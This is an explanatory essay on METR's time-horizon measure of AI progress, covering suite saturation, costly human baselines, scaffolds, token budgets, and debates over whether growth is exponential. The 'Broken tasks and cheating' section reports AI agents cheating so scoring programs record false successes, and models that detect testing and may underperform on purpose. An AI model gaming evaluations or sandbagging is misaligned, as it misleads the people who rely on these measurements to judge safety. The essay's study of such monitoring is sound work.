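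*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also removed the numerical score. It gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for. Researchers who had written the papers graded the results.

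Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. It had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credit for experiments. The two papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only for logistical problems. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The agents' initial ideas were also sensible, and the human authors found them similar to their own first approaches.

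They went wrong when those ideas ran into trouble. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but after five hours it settled on the first method because of basic positive results. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, after small tests. It had 110 hours left, but instead of looking for a seventh approach, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this inference "a huge leap".

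The agents did get warnings. AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, found many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never chose a new direction. It is hard to know how good these AI reviews were, since a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers.

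Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold, and got much the same result. This makes it less likely that the first scaffold caused the result. But they studied only two questions, the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They also gave the agents no option to report failure, which may have contributed to the paper claiming that the problem was impossible.

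### A separate ability, or just longer tasks?

These failures have two possible explanations. Choosing subgoals may be a separate ability that METR's tasks hardly test. Or open-ended tasks may be much longer than they look, in which case models will complete them once their horizons are long enough.

If choosing subgoals is separate, the chance of completing a task is

$$p = q \cdot S(t)$$

where $q$ is the chance of choosing workable subgoals and $S(t)$ is the chance of carrying them out in a task of length $t$. The instructions in METR's suite keep $q$ close to 1, so the horizon mostly measures $S$. Suppose that an AI chooses well 20% of the time and carries out a good plan 90% of the time. It completes 18% of such tasks. If $q$ doesn't improve, a longer horizon barely helps. If the tasks are merely long, the same 18% rises quickly along the success curve. The table uses GPT-5's slope for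 both cases:

| Doublings of the horizon | Success if $q$ stays at 20% | Success if the tasks are merely long |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 18% |
| 1 | 19% | 28% |
| 3 | 20% | 55% |
| 5 | 20% | 79% |

Length alone could easily explain the two rejections. The human authors spent months on their papers. If a paper takes 500 hours, a model with a 40-hour horizon and GPT-5's slope would have an 11% chance of success. It would fail on both papers about four times in five, even if it was as good at choosing subgoals as at everything else.

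The way the agents failed fits this explanation less well. Both Opus 4.8 agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and a 24-hour extension didn't fix either paper. Kirgis and colleagues think more time would have produced a longer paper with the same faults. GPT-5.6 Sol spent its whole budget in just over two days, but it also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions. The agents made their worst decisions in the first day or so, long before the length of the project could have degraded their work.

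METR's philosophical arguments are better evidence for a separate ability, because they take minutes, and a model with a 40-hour horizon should almost never fail at a 15-minute task. A philosopher's ten-minute judgement depends on years of study, but those years shouldn't count towards the task's length, since nobody adds the baseliners' years of experience to the length of a programming task. However, models also fail at some short tasks with definite answers, such as the one about the tallest building. A low score on one kind of short task could therefore be an ordinary gap in ability, with no special connection to choosing subgoals.

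Even if the ability is separate, it is improving. One sign is METR's higher ratings for test designs. Another comes from a machine-learning task, based on unpublished work, that would take an experienced engineer several days to a week. Claude Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the task's five key insights, compared with two for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *METR*, a page of notes on the evaluation. The notes also list poor judgement about the quality of ideas and overconfident conclusions among Mythos Preview's weaknesses.

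AI companies describe even faster progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that OpenAI's model carried out the final stages of another model's training from a fairly vague prompt. Anthropic said in June that people make only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction in its incremental research. Those few decisions could still be essential. If a person makes two of a project's 50 such decisions, their share is 4%, but those two might be which question to study and when to abandon an approach. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 2026) states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

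The evidence suggests that choosing subgoals is partly separate from the ability that time horizon measures, and that it is improving at a rate with no known relation to the horizon's growth. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that are hard to check to remain difficult to establish. A more direct test would give agents the same research question with different amounts of help: no plan, the main idea, or a full list of subgoals. If agents succeeded at a project of several weeks only when given a list that an expert could write in an hour, length wouldn't have been the main obstacle. Epoch AI's later runs are a first step toward such a test, and they suggest that the main idea alone isn't enough.

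## Measuring tasks that take days or weeks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. By early 2026, its suite had few such tasks left for the best models.

### When the curve runs past the data

METR can still fit a success curve to a saturated suite, but the curve crosses 50% at a length beyond almost all of the tasks, so the horizon is an extrapolation. Suppose that the longest tasks in a suite take people a time $t$ and a model succeeds at a share $p$ of them. If the curve passes through that point with slope $b$, the horizon is

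$$h = t \cdot 2^{\frac{1}{b}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

For tasks of 16 hours, this gives:

| Success on 16-hour tasks | Horizon if the slope is 0.4 | Slope 0.6 | Slope 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 70% | 69 hours | 43 hours | 33 hours |
| 80% | 177 hours | 79 hours | 53 hours |
| 90% | 721 hours | 203 hours | 107 hours |

The average slope on METR's tasks is about 0.6. At that slope, if the suite has 20 tasks of 16 hours, succeeding at 18 of them (90%) instead of 16 (80%) raises the horizon from two working weeks to five. The slope affects the horizon as much as the success rate on these long tasks does, although the slope depends partly on how the model did on tasks that take minutes. If a model succeeded at every task on every run, no finite horizon would fit best.

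Claude Opus 4.6 reached this range in February 2026. METR first estimated the model's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes, then revised it to about 12 hours after correcting a mistake in the fit. Cotra gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the two ends of that interval are about 13 months of progress apart.

The interval is so wide because the estimate depends on the very few tasks that the model fails. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks listed at more than eight hours. According to Cotra, Opus 4.6 completed four of them reliably and another ten at least some of the time, which leaves five that it never completed. The number of these failures varies across METR's bootstrap samples. In a simplified version that draws 19 tasks from these 19 with replacement, about 96% of samples contain between two and nine failures, counting repeats. A sample with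 only two failures gives a very long horizon, much longer than a sample with nine.

Cotra didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally, but the results still undermined Cotra's earlier forecast. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon of any model at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By early March, this seemed much too cautious. A model could already complete most of the longest tasks at least sometimes, so its successors were unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later. This argument relies only on the number of tasks completed, which is more reliable than the horizon calculated from it.

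*Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes METR's task suite as nearly saturated only weeks after METR had enlarged it. On May 8, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Horizons of 20 and 40 hours on that suite are both best read as "probably more than 16". METR also lists Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a horizon, and says it has limited capacity and can't promise to cover every notable release.

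In June, METR tried to quickly find an upper limit on what Claude Mythos 5 could do by running it on 38 of the hardest software tasks. METR couldn't find one, and concluded that finding it by testing alone would require developing more hard tasks. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, partly because of a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic.

METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 relied on Anthropic even more. Apart from the contest in training a small language model, METR's main evidence was Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. When a task suite saturates, an outside evaluator therefore loses some independence as well as precision, because it has to get the missing evidence from the company that made the model.

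### Why long tasks are scarce

Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned in April that METR's chart might not stay useful for long. The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. At 75 dollars an hour, the middle of the range that METR paid its HCAST baseliners, and four attempts per task, the wages alone would be:

| Human time | Wages for one task | Wages for 30 tasks |
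|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $300 | $9,000 |
| 8 hours | $2,400 | $72,000 |
| 40 hours | $12,000 | $360,000 |
| 160 hours | $48,000 | $1,440,000 |

HCAST's bonuses for success and speed would raise the cost of four successful attempts at a 160-hour task to $84,000, about half of what METR had spent on all its baselining by the time of its first paper. Failed attempts would add to that cost. If people completed only half of their attempts, as in the original suite, METR would need eight attempts to get four usable times.

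Recruiting would also be harder. A programmer with a job can do an eight-hour task over a weekend, but few can take a month off for a project that METR will throw away. Those who can may be less skilled, or know less about current tools, than those who can't. Collecting the timings also takes at least as long as the work itself. On the recent trend, horizons grow by about a fifth in the month that one baseliner spends on a month-long task.

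METR has therefore relied on estimates for most long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 in the original suite, TH1.0, to 31 in TH1.1, while the number of these with measured human times fell from six to five. The other 26 long tasks in TH1.1 have estimated times, compared with eight in TH1.0. Adding long tasks helps with saturation, since a model can fail a task whether or not anyone has timed it, but estimating their times makes the horizon less certain as a number of hours.

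### A result that depends on 14 tasks

A shortage of tasks can distort horizons well before a suite saturates. During 2025, the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that December that the suite had only 14 tasks in this range. The range covers two doublings, so there were about seven tasks for each. If a model has to complete seven more tasks to double its horizon, each one adds about 10% to the horizon, and three add about 35%.

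In the essay's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed about 60% of tasks that take people one to two hours, yet its 50% horizon was only 59 minutes. It had failed all six of the tasks that take two to four hours, which pulled down the whole curve. Most of the six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on hacking because the skill is dangerous. If so, the horizon partly reflected the company's caution, and a less cautious company could have got a longer horizon from an otherwise similar model.

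A company could also raise its models' measured horizon on purpose. METR has published descriptions of the HCAST tasks, and most of those in the one-to-four-hour range are hacking or machine-learning problems, so a company could buy or generate training examples that resemble them. The essay doesn't accuse any company of doing this to look better on METR's graph, and AI companies want their models to be good at machine learning anyway. But if companies concentrate their training on the kinds of task that METR uses, horizons will rise faster than general ability, even if no one intends to game the measure.

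The essay also suggests that the method produces a steady trend almost automatically. Its author recovered the trend using only each model's overall score, not which tasks it completed, and assuming the same slope for every model. From one second to 30 hours is about 17 doublings. If a suite had the same number of tasks in each doubling, and each model completed everything below its horizon and nothing above it, every additional six percentage points or so of score would double the horizon, and a steady rise in the score would become exponential growth in the horizon.

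But the method does not force scores to rise steadily. If models had stopped improving for a year, their horizons would have stopped growing too. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, added that many other curves give the same exponential trend, including a crude straight-line fit made for the discussion. Another reader checked whether tasks of under a minute create most of the link between length and difficulty, as the essay suggested. Without them, average success still fell by 7.6 percentage points each time task length doubled, compared with 7.2 for the whole suite, though the $R^2$ dropped from 0.83 to 0.51.

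These replies address the claim that the trend is automatic, but not the 14 tasks. Another commenter defended the plot with six years of data and similar trends on other benchmarks. That supports the long-run trend, but it doesn't make any particular model's horizon more accurate. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon drops 40% without METR's public tasks, which supports the essay on this point. The drop could mean that the model had trained on similar problems, or just that it was good at them.

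### How the same models changed in TH1.1

For TH1.1, METR removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and added 73 from HCAST that had passed its quality checks since the first paper. It also revised 53 of the tasks it kept, changing the definitions of 40 and the human times of 26, with 13 in both groups. The added long tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on the old suite to 2.3 times on the new one.

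The horizons themselves changed as well:

| Model | TH1.0 | TH1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min | 3.5 min | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 min | 3.6 min | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 60 min | +7% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 min | 101 min | +18% |
| o3 | 94 min | 121 min | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 min | 214 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 320 min | +11% |

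GPT-5's horizon grew by more than an hour even though the model hadn't changed. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to chance variation between runs. It had no strict rule for choosing tasks, and it thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

The models rank in almost the same order on TH1.0 and TH1.1, but the gaps between their horizons differ. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times that of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on TH1.0 and 91 times on TH1.1. Progress since 2023 therefore looks about 20% faster on TH1.1, even though the two suites share most of their tasks. Comparing one model's TH1.0 horizon with another's TH1.1 horizon could make a change of tasks look like a large difference in ability.

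METR re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the rest were no longer available, others were far behind the best models of their time, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. The trend line since 2019 therefore combines TH1.0 estimates for the earliest models with TH1.1 estimates for most of the later ones.

### Scaffolds and token budgets

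METR also changed the software that runs its tests, from its own program, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the AI Security Institute developed. To separate this change from the change of tasks, METR ran five models on the TH1.0 tasks with both:

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria | Horizon with Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min |
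| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 min | 164 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 270 min |

GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher with Vivaria than with Inspect, so they were probably sensitive to the scaffold or its prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was a third longer with Inspect, but METR found no significant difference in its scores, so chance alone could explain a difference of that size. The software mattered less on the TH1.1 tasks, where o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with Vivaria and 119 with Inspect.

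METR now picks a scaffold for each model from several candidates, including Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. This is fairer than using one scaffold for every model, since a model may do badly with unfamiliar tools. But each horizon then measures a model together with its scaffold, so an employer who uses the same model with a worse scaffold shouldn't expect the same results.

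A model's token budget matters more as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent needs a million tokens for each hour of human work. With a budget of eight million, it runs out on every task longer than eight hours, so its horizon can't be much more than eight hours, however capable it is. In Lyptus Research's hacking tests, a larger budget more than tripled the estimated horizon. METR checks after each set of runs whether the model had enough tokens. For week-long tasks, a generous budget makes every run more expensive, and METR runs each task six times.

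### Broken tasks and cheating

METR generally revised or removed tasks because the instructions were confusing, the scoring program had errors, or a model could easily cheat. The 15 tasks it removed and the 40 it redefined make up about a third of the original suite. Such faults distort the measured horizon more as models improve. An impossible 16-hour task had little effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon, because the model would have failed a sound task of that length anyway. But if two of 20 tasks of that length are impossible, a perfect model solves only the other 18 and scores 90%. At a slope of 0.6, the formula above then gives it a horizon of 203 hours, when its horizon should have no limit.

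Cheating usually raises an agent's score, because the scoring program records a success when the agent hasn't done the task. METR's reviewers find such runs by hand and with language models and keyword searches, then correct the scores.

What they decide can matter a great deal near the top of the suite. Suppose that a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in 14, fails in 4 and cheats in 2. With a slope of 0.6, its horizon would be:

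| Treatment of the two cheating runs | Success rate | Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 80% | 79 hours |
| Leave them out | 78% | 68 hours |
| Count them as failures | 70% | 43 hours |

Counting a run as a failure when the model cheated makes sense for an employer, who needs the work done. But it may understate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. Leaving such runs out makes the model look better than it is if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do.

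A model could also underperform on purpose. According to METR's progress report, AI systems typically detect when they are being tested, and capable ones might hold back. METR's researchers have improved the automatic monitors that look for both cheating and deliberate underperformance. If the monitors miss a model that holds back, its measured horizon will be too short. Underestimating the horizon is more dangerous than overestimating it if people use it to decide whether a model is safe.

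### The November 2026 suite

In November 2026, METR published results from a new suite, TH2. Newsroom America reports that the suite adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original, as well as more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement. Kinniment and colleagues report rapid improvement on skills relevant to AI research, but say in their title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

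Faisal reports a horizon of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra. That is two and a half times the level above which METR considered TH1.1 unreliable, so the figure is worth reporting only because the newer suite has longer tasks. It fits the trend of the previous two years. However, the increase from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to GPT-6 Astra's 40 isn't a clean measure of progress, because the two figures come from different suites, and the last change of suite changed GPT-5's horizon by 55%.

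The human completion times are a larger source of doubt. If they all share an error as large as the one ErnestScribbler considered, a measured 40-hour horizon could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. That range would matter to an employer deciding whether to give an agent two days of work or two weeks.

Kinniment and colleagues introduced a separate index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon. Such an index could help with very long tasks because item response theory can estimate ability without human completion times. An evaluator could add a month-long project to its suite without paying four people to spend a month on it, but would still need projects that the best models sometimes fail and a reliable way to score them.

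## What a doubling of the horizon means

The time horizons METR measures have doubled many times since 2019, but estimates of the doubling time depend on which years and tasks they cover.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, TH1.0 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023, TH1.0 | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
| Since 2023, TH1.1 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024, TH1.0 | 109 days | 10-fold |
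| Since 2024, TH1.1 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

METR published the first five doubling times in January 2026, and Faisal reports the last one. The familiar figure of "about seven months" describes the whole period since 2019, while "about four months" describes the years since 2023. A small change in doubling time can greatly change yearly growth. For the period since 2024, moving from TH1.0 to TH1.1 cut the estimated doubling time by only 20 days but raised yearly growth from 10-fold to 17-fold.

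Errors in the human times change these figures by less than 10%, according to ErnestScribbler. METR found that the curve-fitting mistake it corrected in March 2026 had lengthened strong models' horizons and shortened weak models' horizons, so the January figures make progress look slightly too fast. The choice of years affects the doubling time much more than either error. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put it at 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first eight months of 2025.

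### Ranks, equal steps and a true zero

An ordinal scale only ranks things. The finishing places in a race, for example, don't show whether the winner was ahead by a metre or a lap.

On an interval scale, equal steps mean equal amounts. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 50 and 68.

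A ratio scale has equal steps and a true zero, so it makes sense to say that one amount is twice another. Length, time and temperature in kelvins are all on ratio scales.

A horizon measured in minutes is on a ratio scale, so "the horizon has doubled" is an exact statement about task length. It doesn't follow that the AI's ability has doubled, because ability may have no true zero or equal steps.

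### Lewis's argument

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that no existing measure of AI has units that represent equal steps in capability. Every measure needs one link from the measurement to the thing measured, and another from that thing to what people care about. A maths test score, for example, has to track skill at answering maths questions, and that skill has to track being good at maths. Loose links are enough for ranking, since whoever scores higher is probably better at maths. Claims about *how much* better need almost exact links. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 isn't 50% better at maths than someone who gets 4.

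A few abilities are closely linked to what we measure. A person who runs 100 metres in half the time is twice as fast. But a footballer who runs twice as fast isn't twice as good at football, although speed helps and can be measured on a proper scale. Lewis thinks time horizon is like the footballer's speed.

Treating the horizon as a direct measure of capability gives odd results. Lewis gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, a horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to horizon, the step from one to the other would be larger than all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5, including the invention of language models. The step is this large partly because Opus 4.6 was above the trend, and on 80% horizons it is only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But any quantity that keeps doubling gains more in its latest doubling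 than in its whole history up to then.

On a logarithmic scale, the step from 293 to 719 minutes is only 1.3 doublings, compared with 13.1 from GPT-2's 2 seconds to 293 minutes. This seems closer to most people's impression of the two models, but that impression is the only reason to prefer the logarithm here. Equal steps in log time aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI either, as the flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes shows.

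A doubling does have one precise meaning within METR's suite. If the slope $b$ of the success curve stays the same, doubling the horizon multiplies the odds of success on a task of any length by $e^b$. At METR's average slope of 0.6, that is a factor of 1.8:

| Success rate before | After one doubling | After three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 40% |
| 50% | 65% | 86% |
| 90% | 94% | 98% |

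These are steps on a real scale, but the scale measures the odds of completing METR's tasks. Lewis calls such a scale "the right ruler for the wrong thing", while accepting that careful test design can produce one.

Lewis suggests that economic measures are the least bad alternative because they track something people care about directly. But extrapolating them can also give absurd results. One reader pointed out that if its current trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of gross world product in about three years.

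Lewis's argument is convincing against the claim that AI is "twice as capable" because its horizon has doubled. It is weaker against a forecast that AI will complete week-long software tasks by a certain date, because that forecast is about tasks and doesn't depend on a scale of capability.

### Do evenly spaced tasks create the exponential?

*How to game the METR plot* raised a related criticism of METR's choice of tasks in 2025. It argued that spreading tasks evenly over log time makes a steady rise in a model's score look like a horizon that keeps doubling. Lewis found the same relation in later data, with the score rising about six percentage points per doubling.

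The relation is real, but the spacing of the task lengths affects the score and not the horizon. Suppose each of six models completes every task up to its horizon and nothing longer. One suite has six tasks, of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 hours, and another has 32 tasks, one for each whole number of hours from 1 to 32.

| Horizon | Score on the 6 tasks | Score on the 32 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 17% | 3% |
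| 2 hours | 33% | 6% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 13% |
| 8 hours | 67% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 83% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 100% | 100% |

The score rises steadily on the first suite and keeps doubling on the second, but both suites give the same horizons. METR's researchers similarly reply that they built the suite to span a very wide range of task lengths, and that the range matters more than even spacing. They had to learn from the data whether success falls smoothly as the logarithm of human time rises. Nguyen and Fithian add that release dates are not used to calculate a horizon, so the exponential growth over time is "entirely empirical".

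Lewis has a stronger version of the charge, which blames human time itself. As problems get harder for someone, the time they need may grow exponentially. Lewis could answer a times-table question much faster than a child who hasn't memorised the table, but would need weeks with textbooks to answer an exam question that a doctoral student in mathematics could do far more quickly. Psychologists who study how long people take to answer test questions often use a model of this kind:

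$$\text{time} \propto 2^{\,\text{difficulty} - \text{ability}}$$

If a task that takes humans twice as long counts as one point harder, an AI whose ability rises in a straight line, by one point every few months, will have a horizon that doubles every few months. A child who gets steadily better at maths would also have an exponentially growing horizon, but few people would say that a mathematician is millions of times better at maths than a ten-year-old.

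Human time might grow like this because large tasks consist of smaller ones. If a function takes an hour, a module has four functions, and a program has four modules, then the program takes 16 hours. People might naturally describe the program as two steps up in complexity from the function.

The length of tasks that AI can do has grown exponentially, but the tests can't settle whether ability grew exponentially or in a straight line, because the results fit both descriptions. An employer also may not see twice the benefit when the horizon doubles. Suppose someone splits a 40-hour project into pieces for an AI, spends 15 minutes explaining each piece, and needs a quarter of each piece's length to check the result. This takes 20 hours of the person's time with one-hour pieces and 15 hours with two-hour pieces.

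### Exponential, faster or levelling off

Forecasts depend on the shape of the curve as well as its current slope. It is easiest to describe the possible shapes by what the *logarithm* of the horizon does over time:

| Logarithm of the horizon | What happens to the horizon |
|---|---|
| Rises in a straight line | It doubles at regular intervals |
| Follows a quadratic curve upwards | Each doubling is quicker than the last, but the horizon is finite on every date |
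| Follows a hyperbola | It becomes infinite on a particular date |
| Levels off | It approaches a ceiling |

METR compared some of these curves on models released up to March 2025. An exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line through the horizons themselves or a hyperbola. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, because it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. While growth is still exponential, tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, which is a good reason not to forecast a particular one but isn't evidence that none exists.

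Moss reached a more sceptical conclusion in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. Moss fitted four shapes to the TH1.1 data: linear, quadratic, a power law, and a curve that levels off. All four fitted equally well but gave very different forecasts. The 95% interval for when the horizon reaches 125 years ran from June 2031 to October 2033 on the linear trend and from July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic.

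The shapes are hard to tell apart because they separate slowly. Suppose that one doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Three doublings then take 9.8 months instead of 10.8. A model's horizon has typically been uncertain by about a factor of two in each direction, which is a whole doubling either way, so nobody could reliably detect a difference of one month. Yet in the long run the two assumptions couldn't be further apart. If the first doubling takes a time $D$ and each one is shorter than the last by a fraction $r$, the total time for *all* of them is

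$$D + D(1-r) + D(1-r)^2 + \dots = \frac{D}{r}$$

If the first doubling takes $D = 3.6$ months and each later doubling takes $r = 10\%$ less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months. At a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, it would double ten times in that period.

### How a horizon could become infinite

When the horizon is defined by comparison with people, an infinite horizon means that an AI is at least as good as skilled people at tasks of every length. If such an AI will exist on some date, the horizon has to become infinite by then. A horizon that doubles at regular intervals stays finite, so the horizon's growth would have to become faster than exponential at some point.

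This can happen through steady improvement. Suppose that people's log-odds of success on a task of $t$ minutes are $3 - 0.4\log_2 t$, and an AI's are $5 - b\log_2 t$. The AI is better at short tasks, but while $b$ is above 0.4 its success falls faster as tasks get longer. The table lowers $b$ in equal steps:

| AI's slope $b$ | Ordinary 50% horizon | Longest tasks on which the AI matches people |
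|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.3 hours | 32 minutes |
| 0.7 | 2.4 hours | 1.7 hours |
| 0.6 | 5.4 hours | 17 hours |
| 0.5 | 17 hours | 8.7 working years |
| 0.4 | 97 hours | No limit |

In the last row, the AI beats people at every task length, but its ordinary 50% horizon is still only 97 hours. People also fail at very long tasks, so an AI can beat them at a task it usually fails. Because METR's horizon uses a fixed success rate, it would be infinite only if the AI's success rate stayed above 50% however long the task was.

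An AI with no limit in the right-hand column also needn't be infinitely capable. Lewis makes the same point about chess. The best programs would never lose to a person in any number of games, so their odds of winning a decisive game are unlimited, even though they find only somewhat better moves and avoid clear mistakes.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A measure that doesn't use human time can help show whether progress has really sped up. Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI introduced one in late 2025, now called the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines the results of about 200 models on about 50 benchmarks, although most models have taken only a minority of the tests. The expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

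$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. All three are estimated together from the scores. Some models have scores on several benchmarks, which links the easy benchmarks to the hard ones, so the index can place models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

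The zero and the unit of Epoch AI's index are arbitrary. GPT-5 originally scored 2.7 and now scores 150, because Epoch AI changed the scale. Saying that one model's score is twice another's is therefore meaningless.

On a chart, the index rises in nearly a straight line, while METR's horizon curves steeply upwards. The two are closely correlated, and their shapes differ because the index corresponds roughly to the *logarithm* of the horizon. A steady rise in the index and regular doublings of the horizon are therefore much the same finding about how fast AI is improving.

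We can't tell from the index whether capability itself rises in a straight line. The size of its steps depends on assuming that the sigmoid function $\sigma$ has the right shape for every benchmark, and Lewis notes that other shapes fit about as well. In Ho and colleagues' original estimates, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was possibly twice the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier advance more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggested that sparse data on early models might explain the mismatch, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had made the later advance less noticeable. Lewis thinks the sizes of such gaps come mostly from the assumptions.

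### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the pace of progress had changed on four measures: the index, the logarithm of METR's horizon, a combined score from several maths benchmarks, and a score from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, checked how well they predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This is a better guide for forecasting than how closely each curve fits the past, since a flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly.

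Three of the four measures had accelerated. The best predictions came from two straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024 and work through a problem at length before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that bend steadily upwards also gave good predictions, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a growth rate.

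WeirdML was the exception and showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies may not have trained their models for such conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where companies can train models more easily because programs can check the answers. Progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work.

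Lewis offers a different explanation. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, mostly from HCAST. Because errors compound, a slight improvement in each small action produces a larger gain in success on the longer tasks. Models that improve at a constant rate will then appear to speed up as they move from the short set to the long one, which is about where METR's chart bends.

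The index could have a similar flaw. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in maths, programming and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Lewis estimates that these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's horizon and the index may therefore agree because both switched to tests of reasoning when reasoning models arrived. The trend on WeirdML, a single benchmark that didn't change, has no bend.

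Lewis admits that this is far from conclusive. The same pattern would appear if models really had sped up and the index had correctly accounted for the sharper benchmarks. Neither explanation implies that doublings are still getting shorter. Epoch AI's best fit and Lewis's account each include only one change of pace. METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is no shorter than the 89 to 109 days it had estimated for the period since 2024, although the task suite has changed. A faster but steady exponential is the simplest description of the record so far.

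### Was the growth bought?

Reasoning models write far more text per task than earlier models, which makes each attempt more expensive. If horizons grow only because companies spend more on each attempt, the trend will slow when attempts become too expensive. Epoch AI can't separate the causes of the acceleration because higher spending on running models, more reinforcement learning and reasoning before answering all arrived within a few months of each other.

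In Lyptus Research's hacking tests, giving the same model a larger token budget added 1.8 doublings to its estimated horizon. That is about ten months of progress at the pace Lyptus measured.

But horizons have also grown under a fixed token limit. The AI Security Institute's doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks comes from runs that all had the same limit. Newer models may use more of the tokens they are allowed, and the price per token can differ between models, so a fixed limit doesn't quite mean fixed spending. Still, larger token limits can't explain all of the growth.

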